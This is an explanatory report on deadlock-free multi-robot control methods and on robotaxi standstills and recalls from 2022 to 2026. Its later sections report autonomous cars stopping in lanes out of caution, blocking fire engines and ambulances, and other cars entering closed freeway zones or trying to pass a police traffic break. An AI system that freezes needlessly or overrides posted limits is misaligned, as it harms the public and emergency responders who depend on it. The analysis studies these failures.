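All these methods rely on the safety filter for safety and add something else for progress. In *Filtering for Liveness*, van Wijk, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked whether a filter could enforce progress too. They require recurrence, which means a system may leave a given set of states as long as it returns within a time $T$.

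In one example, a drone moves along a line at a speed of at most 1. It can determine its position only where $\sin x \ge 0$, so regions of length $\pi$ where it can do this alternate with gaps of the same length. An ordinary CBF filter that keeps the drone where it can determine its position would never let it leave the first region. If the drone only has to be in one of these regions at least once every $\pi$ units of time, it can cross each gap at full speed and reach a goal several regions away.

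The filter relies on a backup controller that can bring the system back to the set. It lets the nominal controller act as long as the backup could still bring the system back in time, and switches to the backup just before that becomes impossible.

van Wijk and colleagues call recurrence a form of liveness. Like other deadlines, it is a safety property under Alpern and Schneider's definition, and that is why a filter can enforce it. A requirement to return eventually, with no time limit, would never give the filter a reason to step in.

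The method covers a single system and does not yet solve the problem for groups, where another robot could block the backup route. A robot can also satisfy recurrence by never leaving the set, so the filter forces it toward its goal only if the designer includes the goal in the requirement.

### Making indecision unstable

*Neuromorphic Decision Dynamics for Deadlock-free Safe Navigation in Congested Environments* (Sinhmar, Srivastava and Leonard, October 2026) describes a controller for robots that cannot decide who goes first. The controller makes their indecision unstable, so any slight difference in timing grows until they have an order.

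Janković's review *Instinctive Negotiation by Autonomous Agents in Dense, Unstructured Traffic* (2023) had already connected progress with unstable equilibria, as had *Multiagent Systems With CBF-Based Controllers: Collision Avoidance and Liveness From Instability* by Janković, Santillo and Wang (2024). Sinhmar and colleagues credit both works with recognising the mechanism, but object that they describe the instability without giving a way to create it, and that their results cover only small groups. They add that deadlocks remain stable when robots use only local information. This claim is too broad, since the head-on standstill of two robots with Grover's local filters is a saddle and therefore unstable.

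Under Neuromorphic Decision Dynamics (NDD), each robot keeps to a planned path and changes only its speed. It has a decision state $z_i$, which is positive when the robot tends to speed up and negative when it tends to slow down, and an attention level $a_i$. They change according to

$$\tau_z\frac{dz_i}{dt} = -\rho_z z_i + \tanh(a_i h_i), \qquad \tau_a\frac{da_i}{dt} = -\rho_a a_i + a_0 + \kappa z_i^2.$$

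The term $-\rho_z z_i$ pulls the decision back to zero, where the robot drives at its normal speed. The term with $h_i$, the conflict evidence, pushes it away from zero. Attention multiplies the evidence and rises as the decision becomes stronger. The constants $\tau_z$ and $\tau_a$ set how fast both respond. ("Neuromorphic" refers to the resulting cycle of activation, hold and recovery, which resembles that of a nerve cell.)

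To calculate the evidence, a robot extends its own course and a neighbour's in straight lines and marks the stretch of each line that is less than the safety distance from the other line. It then estimates when each of them will enter and leave its stretch. The evidence adds up three factors for each neighbour:

$$h_i = \sum_j P_{ij}\,W_{ij}\,\tanh\!\left(k_g\,(t_j - t_i)\right).$$

The pressure $P_{ij}$ lies between 0 and 1 and is high if the two robots are on course to come too close. The weights $W_{ij}$ add up to 1 and emphasize the robot's most urgent conflicts, especially those in which it will arrive second. The last factor, in which $t_i$ and $t_j$ are the expected times of entry, is positive if robot $i$ will arrive first and zero if the two will arrive together.

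### The threshold

If all the arrival times are tied, the evidence is zero and so is every decision. Sinhmar and colleagues call this state collective indecision. To see whether it lasts, they calculate how strongly a small change in each robot's decision affects everybody's evidence, and collect the results in a matrix. Indecision becomes unstable when the largest eigenvalue of this matrix exceeds

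$$\lambda^* = \frac{\rho_z\,\rho_a}{a_0}.$$

For two identical robots the matrix is simple. Suppose both are $T$ seconds from the crossing, and a small decision $z$ changes a robot's speed by the fraction $cz$. If robot 1 raises its decision slightly, it will arrive $Tcz$ seconds earlier. Its evidence then rises by $P k_g T c z$, and robot 2's falls by the same amount. The largest eigenvalue is therefore

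$$\lambda = 2\,P\,k_g\,T\,c,$$

and it belongs to the pattern in which one robot speeds up while the other slows down. If both slow down equally, the order of arrival does not change and no evidence builds up, so both return to their normal speed. Mutual yielding dies out, while any difference grows.

With the paper's suggested starting values, $\lambda^*$ is about 0.64. Let $T$ be 3 seconds, $c$ be 1 and $k_g$ be 1.95 per second, so that a gap of half a second counts as a clear lead. At a pressure of 0.05, which the paper uses for a weak conflict, $\lambda$ is 0.58 and the robots keep their speed. At 0.86, which it uses for a critical conflict, $\lambda$ is about 10 and the robots quickly settle on an order. The designer sets these constants once, and the robots then settle on an order only when the pressure is high enough.

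Lehmann and Rabin's proof for the dining philosophers implies that two identical robots in perfect symmetry would still stay undecided. The NDD theorem therefore assumes some difference between the robots, such as sensor noise or slightly different update times, and shows that an arbitrarily small difference is enough for them to reach a decision.

### What the NDD theorem covers

The theorem holds for any finite number of robots, which may differ from each other. It states that they always keep the safety distance, that each group in conflict settles on an order within a limited time, and that all conflicts clear in finite time. The order never forms a ring, so the robots cannot end up in a circular wait like the four cars at the corners of a square. In every group, at least one robot is ahead in all its conflicts and can go. If the robots take too long to settle the order, those due to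 arrive later slow down or stop before the contested stretch.

The guarantee has several conditions:

- Every robot runs NDD and cooperates.
- Robots in conflict can sense each other, and no robot has more than a fixed number of neighbours.
- A change of speed is enough to resolve each conflict, and braking distances and tracking errors have known limits.
- The number of conflicts in an episode is finite.
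- Paths cross at an angle, so head-on meetings are excluded.

The last condition follows from the geometry of the crossing. The contested stretch extends $d/\sin\alpha$ on either side of the crossing point, where $d$ is the safety distance and $\alpha$ is the angle between the robots' headings. As the headings get closer to head-on, this length grows without limit, and so does the range at which the robots have to detect each other.

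By the paper's rule of thumb, robots crossing at a right angle need to sense each other from about 4 metres away if they have a top speed of 1 metre per second, a safety distance of 0.7 metres, a stopping distance of 0.5 metres, a delay of 0.1 seconds and a slowest response time of 0.3 seconds. The required distance rises to about 12 metres at 170 degrees and about 84 metres at 179 degrees. In an exact head-on meeting, no change of speed helps, so NDD requests a new route from the path planner.

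### Tests of NDD

Sinhmar and colleagues simulated robots that drive like cars in groups of 4, 8, 12, 24 and 32, with 50 random layouts for each group size. In all 250 runs, every robot reached its goal, kept the safety distance of 0.7 metres and stayed on its path, though larger groups took longer.

They ran the same layouts with ORCA, with centralised and decentralised CBF filters, and with LivePoint, a method that combines barrier functions with speed control. LivePoint had the highest success rate of these, but it was below 100% and fell as groups grew. ORCA and both CBF filters did worse, and on average their robots came closer to each other than the safety distance allowed. The team also ran two crowded scenes with 15 robots and counted the pairs that came too close:

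| Method | Robots cross a circle to roughly opposite points | Two streams of robots intersect |
|---|---|---|
| NDD | 0 | 0 |
| LivePoint | 6 | 15 |
| ORCA | 9 | 20 |
| Decentralised CBF filter | 16 | 41 |

These results support the theorem more than a general ranking of the methods. All paths in the 250 layouts crossed at 70 degrees or more, well within the conditions NDD needs. A CBF filter guarantees separation for the kind of motion it assumes, so its many collisions suggest that the simulated cars, which cannot move sideways, did not meet its assumptions. The success rate counts both collisions and failures to arrive as failures, so it does not show how often the other methods deadlocked.

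The team then tested six small TurtleBot3 robots, which drove at about 0.2 metres per second and did not communicate with each other. An overhead motion-capture system supplied their positions. In two runs of the same crossing, each robot's starting position differed by only 0.8 to 2.5 centimetres, but the order changed completely, with Robot 2 going first in one run and last in the other. The theory predicts this sensitivity, which means that nobody can tell in advance which robot will go first. An operator would have to add a rule to give an ambulance priority.

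### The yielding matrix

In November 2026, Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou proposed a method in which the designer does express such preferences, in *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution*. The method is meant for warehouse robots that drive along straight corridors through a shared junction. A central computer receives every robot's state and sets all their accelerations together.

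The safety rule requires that, in every pair of robots, at least one is further from the centre of the junction than its own stopping distance plus a margin. In the simulation, a robot moving at 3 metres per second needs 4.4 metres to stop. The margin is 4 metres, so the robot counts as inside the junction once it is within 8.4 metres of the centre.

The yielding matrix $Q$ has an entry $q_{ij}$ for every ordered pair of robots. It does not appear in the safety rule, only in the cost that the computer minimises. For two robots with accelerations $u_1$ and $u_2$, its contribution is, apart from a constant,

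$$S\,u_1u_2 - B\,\Delta\,(u_1-u_2).$$

Here $S$ is the sum of the two entries, $\Delta$ is $q_{12}$ minus $q_{21}$, and $B$ is the maximum braking, written as a positive number. If $q_{12}$ is the larger entry, $\Delta$ is positive and the cost falls when $u_1$ exceeds $u_2$, so robot 2 yields. The constant $\nu$ sets the weight of the nominal commands relative to these preferences.

Rostomyan and colleagues define deadlock as a state in which all robots are at rest, all commands are zero and no robot has cleared the junction. They prove that no such state exists if the nominal controller commands every robot at rest to accelerate and the matrix favours one robot over each of the others.

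The proof uses the fact that a robot's stopping distance depends on the square of its speed. At zero speed, a small acceleration does not immediately change the stopping distance, so the safety rule does not limit it. The cost function alone then determines the accelerations, and at least one robot always accelerates, because the favoured robot must do so if none of the others does. With the simulation's settings of $\nu=0.9$, $q_{12}=2$ and $q_{21}=1$, two robots at rest start to accelerate at about 3.0 and 2.9 metres per second squared, and the safety rule later slows one of them.

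The drawback of this freedom at zero speed is that the program may exceed the safety rule by a limited amount, known as slack, so that it always has a solution. To keep the system safe, the designer has to calculate the largest possible slack and enlarge the margin to compensate. Changing the cost function cannot remove the part of the slack that comes from the limit on braking.

The preferences also have to be moderate, since large entries could leave the program without a unique best answer. It is enough that, for each robot, the averages of $q_{ij}$ and $q_{ji}$ over all partners add up to less than $\nu/(1-\nu)$ in absolute value. This limit is 9 for $\nu=0.9$ but only 0.11 for $\nu=0.1$.

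In the simulations, two robots started 30 metres from the centre of the junction. Swapping the two matrix entries reversed the order in which they crossed. In another run, the favoured robot broke down 10 metres before the centre, and the other went ahead. A fixed order of precedence would have left it waiting. But if the favoured robot breaks down inside the junction, the other waits at the edge until somebody clears the way.

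The theorem covers any number of robots, but the simulations had only two, and the team did not test real robots. The proof rules out a complete standstill but not livelock, in which robots keep starting and braking, and it puts no limit on how long a robot has to wait.

### Can local rules guarantee both?

The methods differ mainly in where they get the information and the asymmetry that progress requires.

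| Remedy | Communication | What settles the order | Who must follow the rule | Room needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | None | Chance, or a convention such as keeping right | Everybody, if it is a convention | Space to sidestep |
| Planned escape | None, if robots sense each other | No order: the robots swap places | All robots in the deadlock | A clear circle of floor |
| Liveness sets | None, except for the auction after an exact tie | A small difference in speed, or the bids | Both robots, or one that makes the whole adjustment | At least one robot length before the crossing |
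| Appointed leader | A link to every robot | The language model | All followers | A free route for the leader |
| Risk-based detour | Positions and velocities of all other robots | The detours, not a fixed order | All robots | Space for the detour |
| NDD | None | A small difference in timing | All robots | Paths that cross at an angle, and distance to brake |
| Yielding matrix | A central computer | Preferences set in advance, which a breakdown can override | All robots | Space to wait outside the junction |

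NDD comes closest to a local guarantee of both safety and progress. Its robots need no messages, assigned priorities or knowledge of the group's size. But the guarantee is local only in the information each robot uses. Someone still has to install the same type of controller, with compatible settings, in every robot. Sinhmar and colleagues leave to future work groups in which some agents follow other rules. Of the seven remedies, only the liveness sets include a procedure for dealing with an agent that ignores the rule, and the robot's top speed can limit that procedure.

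None of the guarantees applies when the two delivery robots meet in a corridor wide enough for only one, because one robot has to reverse. The path planner controls whether a robot reverses, and if both robots use identical planners, they can both back out and return at the same time.

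## Driverless cars that stop in traffic, up to the San Francisco blackout of December 2025

Much like the filtered robots, driverless taxis can usually fall back on stopping when their software cannot determine what to do. Stopping keeps the car from driving into anything, but on a public street it also takes up a lane that buses, ambulances and other driverless taxis need. Much of the evidence of this problem comes from San Francisco, where Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors, and Waymo, a sister company of Google, carried passengers in driverless cars.

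### Minimal risk conditions and remote assistance

An automated vehicle that cannot continue its trip is supposed to come to a stable stop, which engineers call a minimal risk condition. According to WIRED's *Cruise’s Robot Car Outages Are Jamming Up San Francisco* (2022), Cruise programmed its cars to pull over and turn on their hazard lights if they had a technical problem or met road conditions they could not handle.

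Many stops instead begin when a car requests remote help. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains that a Waymo car that is unsure how to proceed contacts a remote assistant, who can suggest an action but does not take control of the car. If the car waits in a traffic lane for the reply, the assistant's response time determines how long it blocks the road.

It is debatable whether a car that waits like this has reached a minimal risk condition. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, connects the question to the levels of automation in the industry standard SAE J3016. A level 4 system has to handle its own failures, while a level 3 system may rely on a person to take over. Smith thinks a car that pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not is arguably level 3. For four years he has pushed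 for the standard to set minimum requirements for a minimal risk condition, so that not every stop would qualify.

The companies defended stopping as a way to prevent collisions. A Cruise spokesperson told Guzman (2023), in *Waymo and Cruise ditched safety drivers*, that erring on the side of caution was integral to the cars' design. In August 2023, a Cruise car with a television reporter on board stopped diagonally across two lanes of 19th Avenue, which carries over 100,000 vehicles a day, and stayed there for 20 minutes. Cruise said the car would have had to change lanes several times because of roadworks ahead, and that stopping safely was better than continuing.

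The City and County of San Francisco (2023) quoted this explanation in comments to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, and objected to its reasoning. Stopping to prevent a minor crash may pose the least risk to the car and those near it, but it can also delay a fire engine on its way to people elsewhere.

NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024), which closed a 20-month inquiry into Cruise, partly supports the companies. None of the immobilised cars NHTSA reviewed had caused a crash or an injury. NHTSA also found that the risk depends heavily on where the car stands and whether its hazard lights make it easy to see. Such a review would probably miss the harm from a delayed ambulance.

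### Clusters of stalled Cruise cars

On the evening of 18 May 2022, Cruise lost contact with its entire fleet for 20 minutes. Internal documents seen by WIRED describe cars stopped in the street while staff could not locate them or use the system for steering stopped cars to the roadside. Cruise maintained that the cars had been able to pull over by themselves.

On 28 June, nearly 60 Cruise cars stopped over a 90-minute period after losing contact with a company server. One driver, Calvin Hu, pulled up behind two of them at a junction. They didn't move when the light turned green, and more Cruise cars stopped behind him, trapping him, another driver and a bus. He got out by driving over the kerb of the median. The City and County of San Francisco counted 13 stalled cars blocking several lanes of Gough Street. Removing them by hand took hours.

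In both cases, all the cars lost the same connection and ran the same fallback. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The cars blocked whole streets because they all used the fallback at once. If single cars had lost contact at different times and places, other drivers could have gone around them.

Cruise told NHTSA in March 2023 that it had made improvements and had not seen a cluster of that size since. On 11 August, ten of its cars stopped on narrow streets in the North Beach neighbourhood. Cruise first blamed limited bandwidth during a music festival more than four miles away. Five days later it said instead that a pedestrian had deliberately touched one of the cars and triggered the kind of stop that follows a crash. City officials were not convinced, because the cars had stopped on more than one street and the videos did not clearly show how touching one car could have caused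 all the queues.

The city also listed the other occasions since September 2022 on which more than one Cruise car had stalled or driven badly. Seventeen involved two cars, nine involved three to six, and two involved eight or more. These add up to 28, although the accompanying text gives 21. The list does not include causes, so it can't show how often one Cruise car blocked another.

One stall that August foreshadowed the blackout. A Cruise car reportedly blocked the junction of Scott and Oak streets for about 30 minutes while police and parking officers directed traffic by hand, because a fire had knocked out the signal. In its comments, the city asked NHTSA to investigate how driverless cars would perform during power cuts, signal failures and mobile network overloads.

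### The fire department's complaints

By 16 August 2023 the city had processed reports of 431 incidents with driverless Cruise cars, including bad driving as well as stops. Its fire department had written more than 43 reports of Cruise cars interfering with its crews. In *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders*, a presentation by city officials, Nicholson, Luttropp and colleagues (2023) gave totals of about 50 fire department reports for that year and almost 600 reported incidents overall, counting both companies.

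Some reports concerned cars that drove over fire hoses or into emergency scenes, and others concerned cars that stopped in the way. On 16 May, three Cruise cars blocked the entrance to a fire station. On 26 July, a Cruise car drove into the scene of a fire, and 30 minutes passed before remote staff directed it out. Firefighters often could not talk directly to a car's remote adviser and had to relay messages over the city's emergency radio system. The fire chief, Jeanine Nicholson, complained that it was not her crews' job to "babysit their vehicles" (Fortune, 2023).

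The city believes its counts are too low, since firefighters and bus drivers rarely stop mid-job to file a report. The counts also can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because the companies kept much of their data on stops confidential. Cruise disclosed that its staff had to retrieve cars from the street 177 times between January and mid-July 2023, taking 14 minutes on average. The city pointed out that Cruise had not explained the point from which it measured this time.

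### Three Waymos on a dead-end street

On 6 December 2025, a TikTok user filmed three Waymo cars stopped on a narrow street in San Francisco. The video of the "Waymo standoff" drew millions of views.

A standoff between Waymo cars in San Francisco began when two empty ones touched at low speed during a multi-point turn on a congested dead-end street, according to a company statement quoted in Zhou's *Waymo Vehicle ‘Standoff’ in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness* (2025). ABC30's *3 Waymo self-driving cars in 'standoff' cause traffic jam in San Francisco* (2025) reports that another Waymo coming down the hill appeared to have stopped when it sensed them. A man who had just driven out of his garage was stuck behind it.

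The contact explains why the two cars stopped, but not why they stayed there. InsideEVs' *Causing “Waymo” Problems Than Necessary!* describes the usual procedure. A Waymo that detects an abnormal force goes into a minimal risk condition while remote staff review its sensor data. The staff can suggest a way out, and if the car still cannot move, the company sends somebody to fetch it. In a second clip, a technician got into one of the cars and moved it, which made room for another to drive off. It is unclear from Waymo's statement whether its remote staff had tried to free the cars before that. A human driver would probably have tried backing up a metre or two, which might have been enough.

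Ahmed Banafa, a computing expert whom Zhou interviewed, thought the incident exposed a weakness in how driverless cars deal with each other. He said each car acts independently to stay safe, which can cause confusion when they meet in a tight space. That may be true in general, but the video starts after the contact and does not show the cars hesitating over who should go first. The available evidence suggests that the car coming downhill was waiting for the two that had touched, and that those two were waiting for a person.

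A video from November 2024, which Zhou also describes, looks more like the case of the two delivery robots in the corridor. Two Waymos stood behind a delivery van. A third had stopped while apparently trying to pass the van from the opposite direction, with a fourth close behind it. If the cars on each side needed the space that the others occupied, this was a circular wait, and the fourth car made it harder to resolve by keeping the third from backing up. It is unclear from the clip whether the cars were waiting for each other.

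### The blackout of 20 December 2025

Two weeks after the standoff, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there, Fortune reported. Traffic lights went dark across much of the city.

Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes a car asks remote staff to confirm that it may go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), posted on 23 December, reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the Saturday of the blackout. But the outage also caused a "concentrated spike" in confirmation requests. The backlog delayed answers, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the checks "out of an abundance of caution" when its service was new, and they had worked during smaller outages.

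More detail came out after the state regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission, asked for it. Waymo at first refused to disclose the number of stalled cars because it considered this a trade secret, as Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported, but Waymo (2026) released some figures in a filing three weeks later. The city responded with its own records in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Together with Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell (2025), in *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?*, who looked at complaints to 311, the city's non-emergency line, these documents give the following sequence:

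| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | First signal outages | Waymo |
| 14:20 | Firefighters reach the substation and find a Waymo blocking traffic | SFMTA |
| About 14:30 | First 311 complaint about a stalled Waymo, at a dark signal | Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell |
| About 15:00 | Waymo starts to recall cars because its own depots have power cuts | Waymo |
| About 17:00 | Confirmation requests rise far above the usual number | Waymo |
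| 17:14 | An ambulance sets out and meets a disabled Waymo on the way; it arrives 40 minutes late | SFMTA |
| 17:55 | Waymo suspends its service | Waymo |
| 18:00 to 20:00 | Reports of stalled cars reach their peak | SFMTA |

Waymo says its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals in the first hours. Early complaints show that at least some cars were already in the way, though a few stalled cars do not amount to a backlog.

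At some point between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which, by the regulator's definition, the car could not proceed without outside help. The Voice of San Francisco explains that some cars stopped more than once, so several reports were wrong to give this as the number of stalled cars. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. In the rest, someone had to come and move the car. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports 62 retrievals by Waymo's roadside staff or tow trucks and two more cases in which police or firefighters moved a car, though the city found at least four such cases involving police or firefighters.

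Dividing 1,593 stops by 7,000 crossings would not give a failure rate for dark signals, because Waymo says the total includes stops with other causes, such as a car held up behind another stationary vehicle. The company has not told the city where the stops happened or how long they lasted, beyond the two-minute minimum.

City records list 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the Saturday before. The records mention several cars in a quarter of these incidents. Seven incidents involved blocked buses or trams, one of which was delayed by 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. Most of the day's extra emergency calls were unrelated to driverless cars, and the city concedes that it can be hard to separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut.

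### How the backlog could grow so fast

Suppose remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute, and the fleet normally sends 15. Nobody waits long. If a blackout raises the number to 25, the queue grows by five cars every minute. With $a$ requests arriving and $s$ answers going out per minute, a car that asks $t$ minutes after the surge begins has to wait

$$\frac{(a-s)\,t}{s}$$

minutes. With these invented numbers, the wait reaches two minutes after only eight minutes, and 7.5 minutes after half an hour, when 150 cars are in the queue. If requests then fall back to 15 a minute, the queue takes another half hour to clear.

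This would help explain why reports peaked after Waymo suspended its service. The cars also still had to return to their depots through the same dark junctions. It also supports the view of Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, who told Fortune that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began to have trouble. He called the blackout an "operational management failure" and did not think the cars' software had failed.

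A single car that checks with a remote operator before crossing a junction with no working traffic lights loses little time and may avoid a crash. On an ordinary day, requests from a large fleet are spread out, so a small staff can handle them. In a blackout, hundreds of cars send requests at about the same time. According to KQED, Waymo had about 70 remote operators for some 3,000 cars nationwide in March 2026. The company has not published how many operators were on duty on the evening of the San Francisco blackout or how many requests they received.

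In its December post, Waymo promised to give the cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". With fewer checks, the cars would send fewer requests, but they would also have to rely more on their own decisions at junctions where human drivers are improvising.

### What else may have kept the cars in place

Smith wrote his analysis before Waymo's explanation appeared and later added a quotation from it. He calls his account of the causes speculation. He suggests that the power cut may have taken down wireless communications, so that the cars could not receive help at all, or that the assistants could reach the cars but the cars' software rejected everything they suggested. He also suspects that Waymo had a poor system for sorting and assigning requests once there were too many, a problem he has seen elsewhere in the industry. This could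 have made delays longer than the staff shortage alone would have.

The backlog Waymo described fits Smith's suspicion about the handling of requests, but it does not show whether the company sorted them badly or had too few people. There is also some evidence of a communication problem. A Waymo spokesperson told Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell on 22 December that the outage's effect on "local connectivity" had delayed some confirmations. In its post the next day and its January filing, the company attributed the delays only to the number of requests. Since more than 96% of the long stops ended with the car driving on, a complete loss of contact cannot have been the main cause, but slow or patchy connections may have contributed. Nothing Waymo published supports or rules out the idea that cars rejected advice.

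Smith was also struck by pictures of Waymos blocking other Waymos. The order in which the cars get answers then matters. If car A is waiting in the junction with car B behind it, B can't act on an answer until A has moved. By then the scene may have changed, and B may have to request another. Smith points out that a company may struggle to clear such a jam if its system treats each car independently.

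### Which kinds of standstill these were

None of the companies' explanations involves an undesired equilibrium, the resting point that a safety filter can create. The other three kinds fit some of the events, with varying certainty:

| Event | Kind of standstill | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise fleet, May and June 2022 | None of the four exactly: a shared loss of contact set off the same fallback in every car | Internal documents and Cruise's explanation |
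| North Beach, August 2023 | Unknown | Cruise gave two different explanations |
| Dark signal at Scott and Oak, August 2023 | Perhaps freezing | Only the car's behaviour is known |
| 19th Avenue, August 2023 | Freezing | Cruise judged the lane changes worse than a stop |
| Delivery van, November 2024 | Perhaps a circular wait | A video that shows positions but not reasons |
| Dead-end street, December 2025 | None of the four clearly: two cars stopped after contact and stayed until staff came, and another waited for them | Waymo's statement and videos of the aftermath |
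| Blackout, December 2025 | Backlog, possibly with circular waits in places | Waymo's account, city records and pictures |

The pictures of cars blocking each other during the blackout do not prove a circular wait. If ten cars are lined up behind one that is waiting for an answer, they are in a queue, which clears as soon as the answer arrives. Waymo's logs could show whether any of the jams involved a circular wait.

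## Robotaxi jams and the cost of less caution, 2026

After the December 2025 blackout, Waymo promised to improve its emergency protocols, work with the mayor's office on preparedness plans, and send its cars information about regional outages. Even so, groups of stopped Waymos blocked roads again in April and July 2026, though perhaps not for the same reason. In China, a much larger group of another company's cars stopped in March.

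### A flashing red light in Atlanta

In mid-April, a broken traffic light in Atlanta was flashing red. The Miami Herald's *Waymo brings traffic to a standstill in major American city* describes a video of three Waymos, each stopped at the white line, blocking all traffic in one direction. People got out of the cars behind them and walked around the junction, filming.

American drivers treat a flashing red light as a stop sign, stopping and then going when the way is clear. Waymo did not immediately respond to a request for comment, and the cause remains unconfirmed. The cars may have been waiting for a remote assistant's confirmation, as many did in the blackout, or they may have frozen because their software rated every moment unsafe for crossing. A queue is unlikely because all three cars were at the line.

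The update Waymo announced in December might not have helped here. The problem was one broken signal rather than a regional outage, so the cars may have had no outage information to act on.

### Dead batteries after the fireworks

On 4 July, dozens of Waymos stalled in traffic after the fireworks at San Francisco's Golden Gate Bridge, according to Popa's *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (2026). Crews had to tow away several that had run out of charge. BGR's *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (2026) adds that the batteries apparently ran down while the cars sat in the jam, and that staff and firefighters took several hours to reach and clear them.

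The cars with empty batteries did not stop out of caution, and they may not have caused the jam that trapped them. Other Waymos stood in junctions full of pedestrians. They may have frozen out of caution, like Trautman's robot in the cafeteria, or been stuck behind other traffic. Neither report gives the number of cars in each situation.

A rough calculation suggests that the jam alone did not empty the batteries. The Jaguar I-PACE, one of Waymo's models, has a 90 kilowatt-hour battery. Assuming a stationary car's computers, sensors and air conditioning draw 4 kilowatts, two hours in traffic would use 8 kilowatt-hours, about 9% of a full charge. The stranded cars had therefore probably entered the area with little charge left, which Waymo could have prevented by planning for a long delay.

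Once some cars had died, the jam could sustain itself, because the dead cars could not move without tow trucks and the tow trucks needed the road that the cars were blocking. This is close to a circular wait, although crews could break it by working inwards from the edge of the jam.

At least two Waymos made the opposite mistake that weekend and drove over lit fireworks in the road. At least one of the cars caught fire.

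### A hundred stopped cars in Wuhan

Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, had a larger failure in Wuhan, China, on 31 March. Its cars began to stop on main roads and elevated expressways at 20:57, according to a police report that TechNode (2026) summarises. Some stood in fast lanes with their hazard lights flashing. Reuters (2026) reported that a traffic officer put the number of stopped cars at 100 or more, and Gioino (2026) writes that passengers were stuck for up to two hours.

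One passenger, Lu Guanggu, described the evening to Wang (2026) in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*. Lu's car stopped on an elevated part of the Third Ring Road, and nobody answered repeated calls to customer service. After about half an hour, the car played a recorded message citing a "network issue". Lu could have opened the doors but stayed inside because of the passing traffic.

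The only official explanation is a preliminary finding of a system malfunction. City transport officials promised on 2 April to publish the results of their investigation. By early September, Baidu had not disclosed what went wrong, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), a report on the service's return.

Unofficial accounts suggest a communications failure. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the cars had more likely lost contact with the company's servers than suffered a fault in their driving software. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary published a hundred days after the event, states as fact that the lost connection triggered a minimal-risk stop on the spot. These accounts agree, but they may all be based on what Apollo Go's customer service told passengers that night. If they are right, the failure was the same kind as Cruise's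 in 2022, when dozens of cars lost contact with a server and all used the same fallback.

In Wuhan, other vehicles rear-ended some of the stationary robotaxis, though police reported no injuries. In the Cruise stalls that NHTSA reviewed, no stopped car had caused a crash. Stopping is fairly safe on a slow city street but dangerous in the fast lane of an expressway, where drivers have little time to react. Zhu thought the cars should have been able to pull over.

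Apollo Go suspended service throughout Wuhan the next day and restarted it in August, at first only in outlying districts with simpler traffic. On 18 August 2026, it updated the risk notice in its app to list network failures and power cuts among the risks that passengers accept when they book a ride. FintecDaily also mentions a smaller stall in July 2024, when several of the company's cars blocked a street in Wuhan.

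### Waymo's more assertive cars

Waymo had begun to make its cars less cautious before the blackout. In *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, published on 2 December, Bindley (2025) quotes Chris Ludwick, a Waymo product manager, who said the company had been trying to make the cars "confidently assertive". Ludwick considered this necessary for a larger service in San Francisco, because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic.

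Waymos used to wait at stop signs for drivers who had arrived at the same moment. One regular passenger recalled sitting in one for several minutes behind a double-parked car while somebody unloaded furniture. By autumn 2025, she found that the cars manoeuvred as well as a human driver, though they sometimes came uncomfortably close to other vehicles.

Ludwick gave the example of a delivery truck blocking the lane on a road with a double yellow line. Traffic rules forbid drivers to cross the line, but also to obstruct traffic. A car that treats the first rule as absolute waits until the truck leaves. A human driver would check for oncoming traffic and go around, and Waymo's cars now do the same. This change removes one cause of standstills and might have helped the Waymos that met beside a delivery van in November 2024.

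Assertiveness also has drawbacks. Bindley reports that one Waymo set off at a four-way stop alongside the car next to it instead of waiting its turn, and that police in San Bruno stopped another after it made an illegal U-turn. Ludwick declined to discuss individual cases.

### Cars that went on when they should have stopped

The more serious failures of 2026 happened on freeways. In May, Waymo suspended its freeway service in the Bay Area and three other places after a passenger reported that a car had driven through an active work zone. The next month it recalled over 3,800 cars (Dent, 2026, *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*). Several had driven past ramp-closure signs, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.

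The problem returned in the autumn. Recall papers cited in Rivers' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) list eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. In one case, three Waymos entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates this case to 5 November, so it is unclear how the case relates to the three incidents on 9 November.

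Another Waymo met a traffic break on Highway 280, in which police weave slowly across all lanes with their lights on to hold back the traffic behind them. The car tried to pass the patrol cars and briefly drove onto the shoulder before they blocked it. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, thinks such situations are hard for driverless cars because the police temporarily replace the posted rules. Even a driver who has never seen a traffic break usually understands not to overtake.

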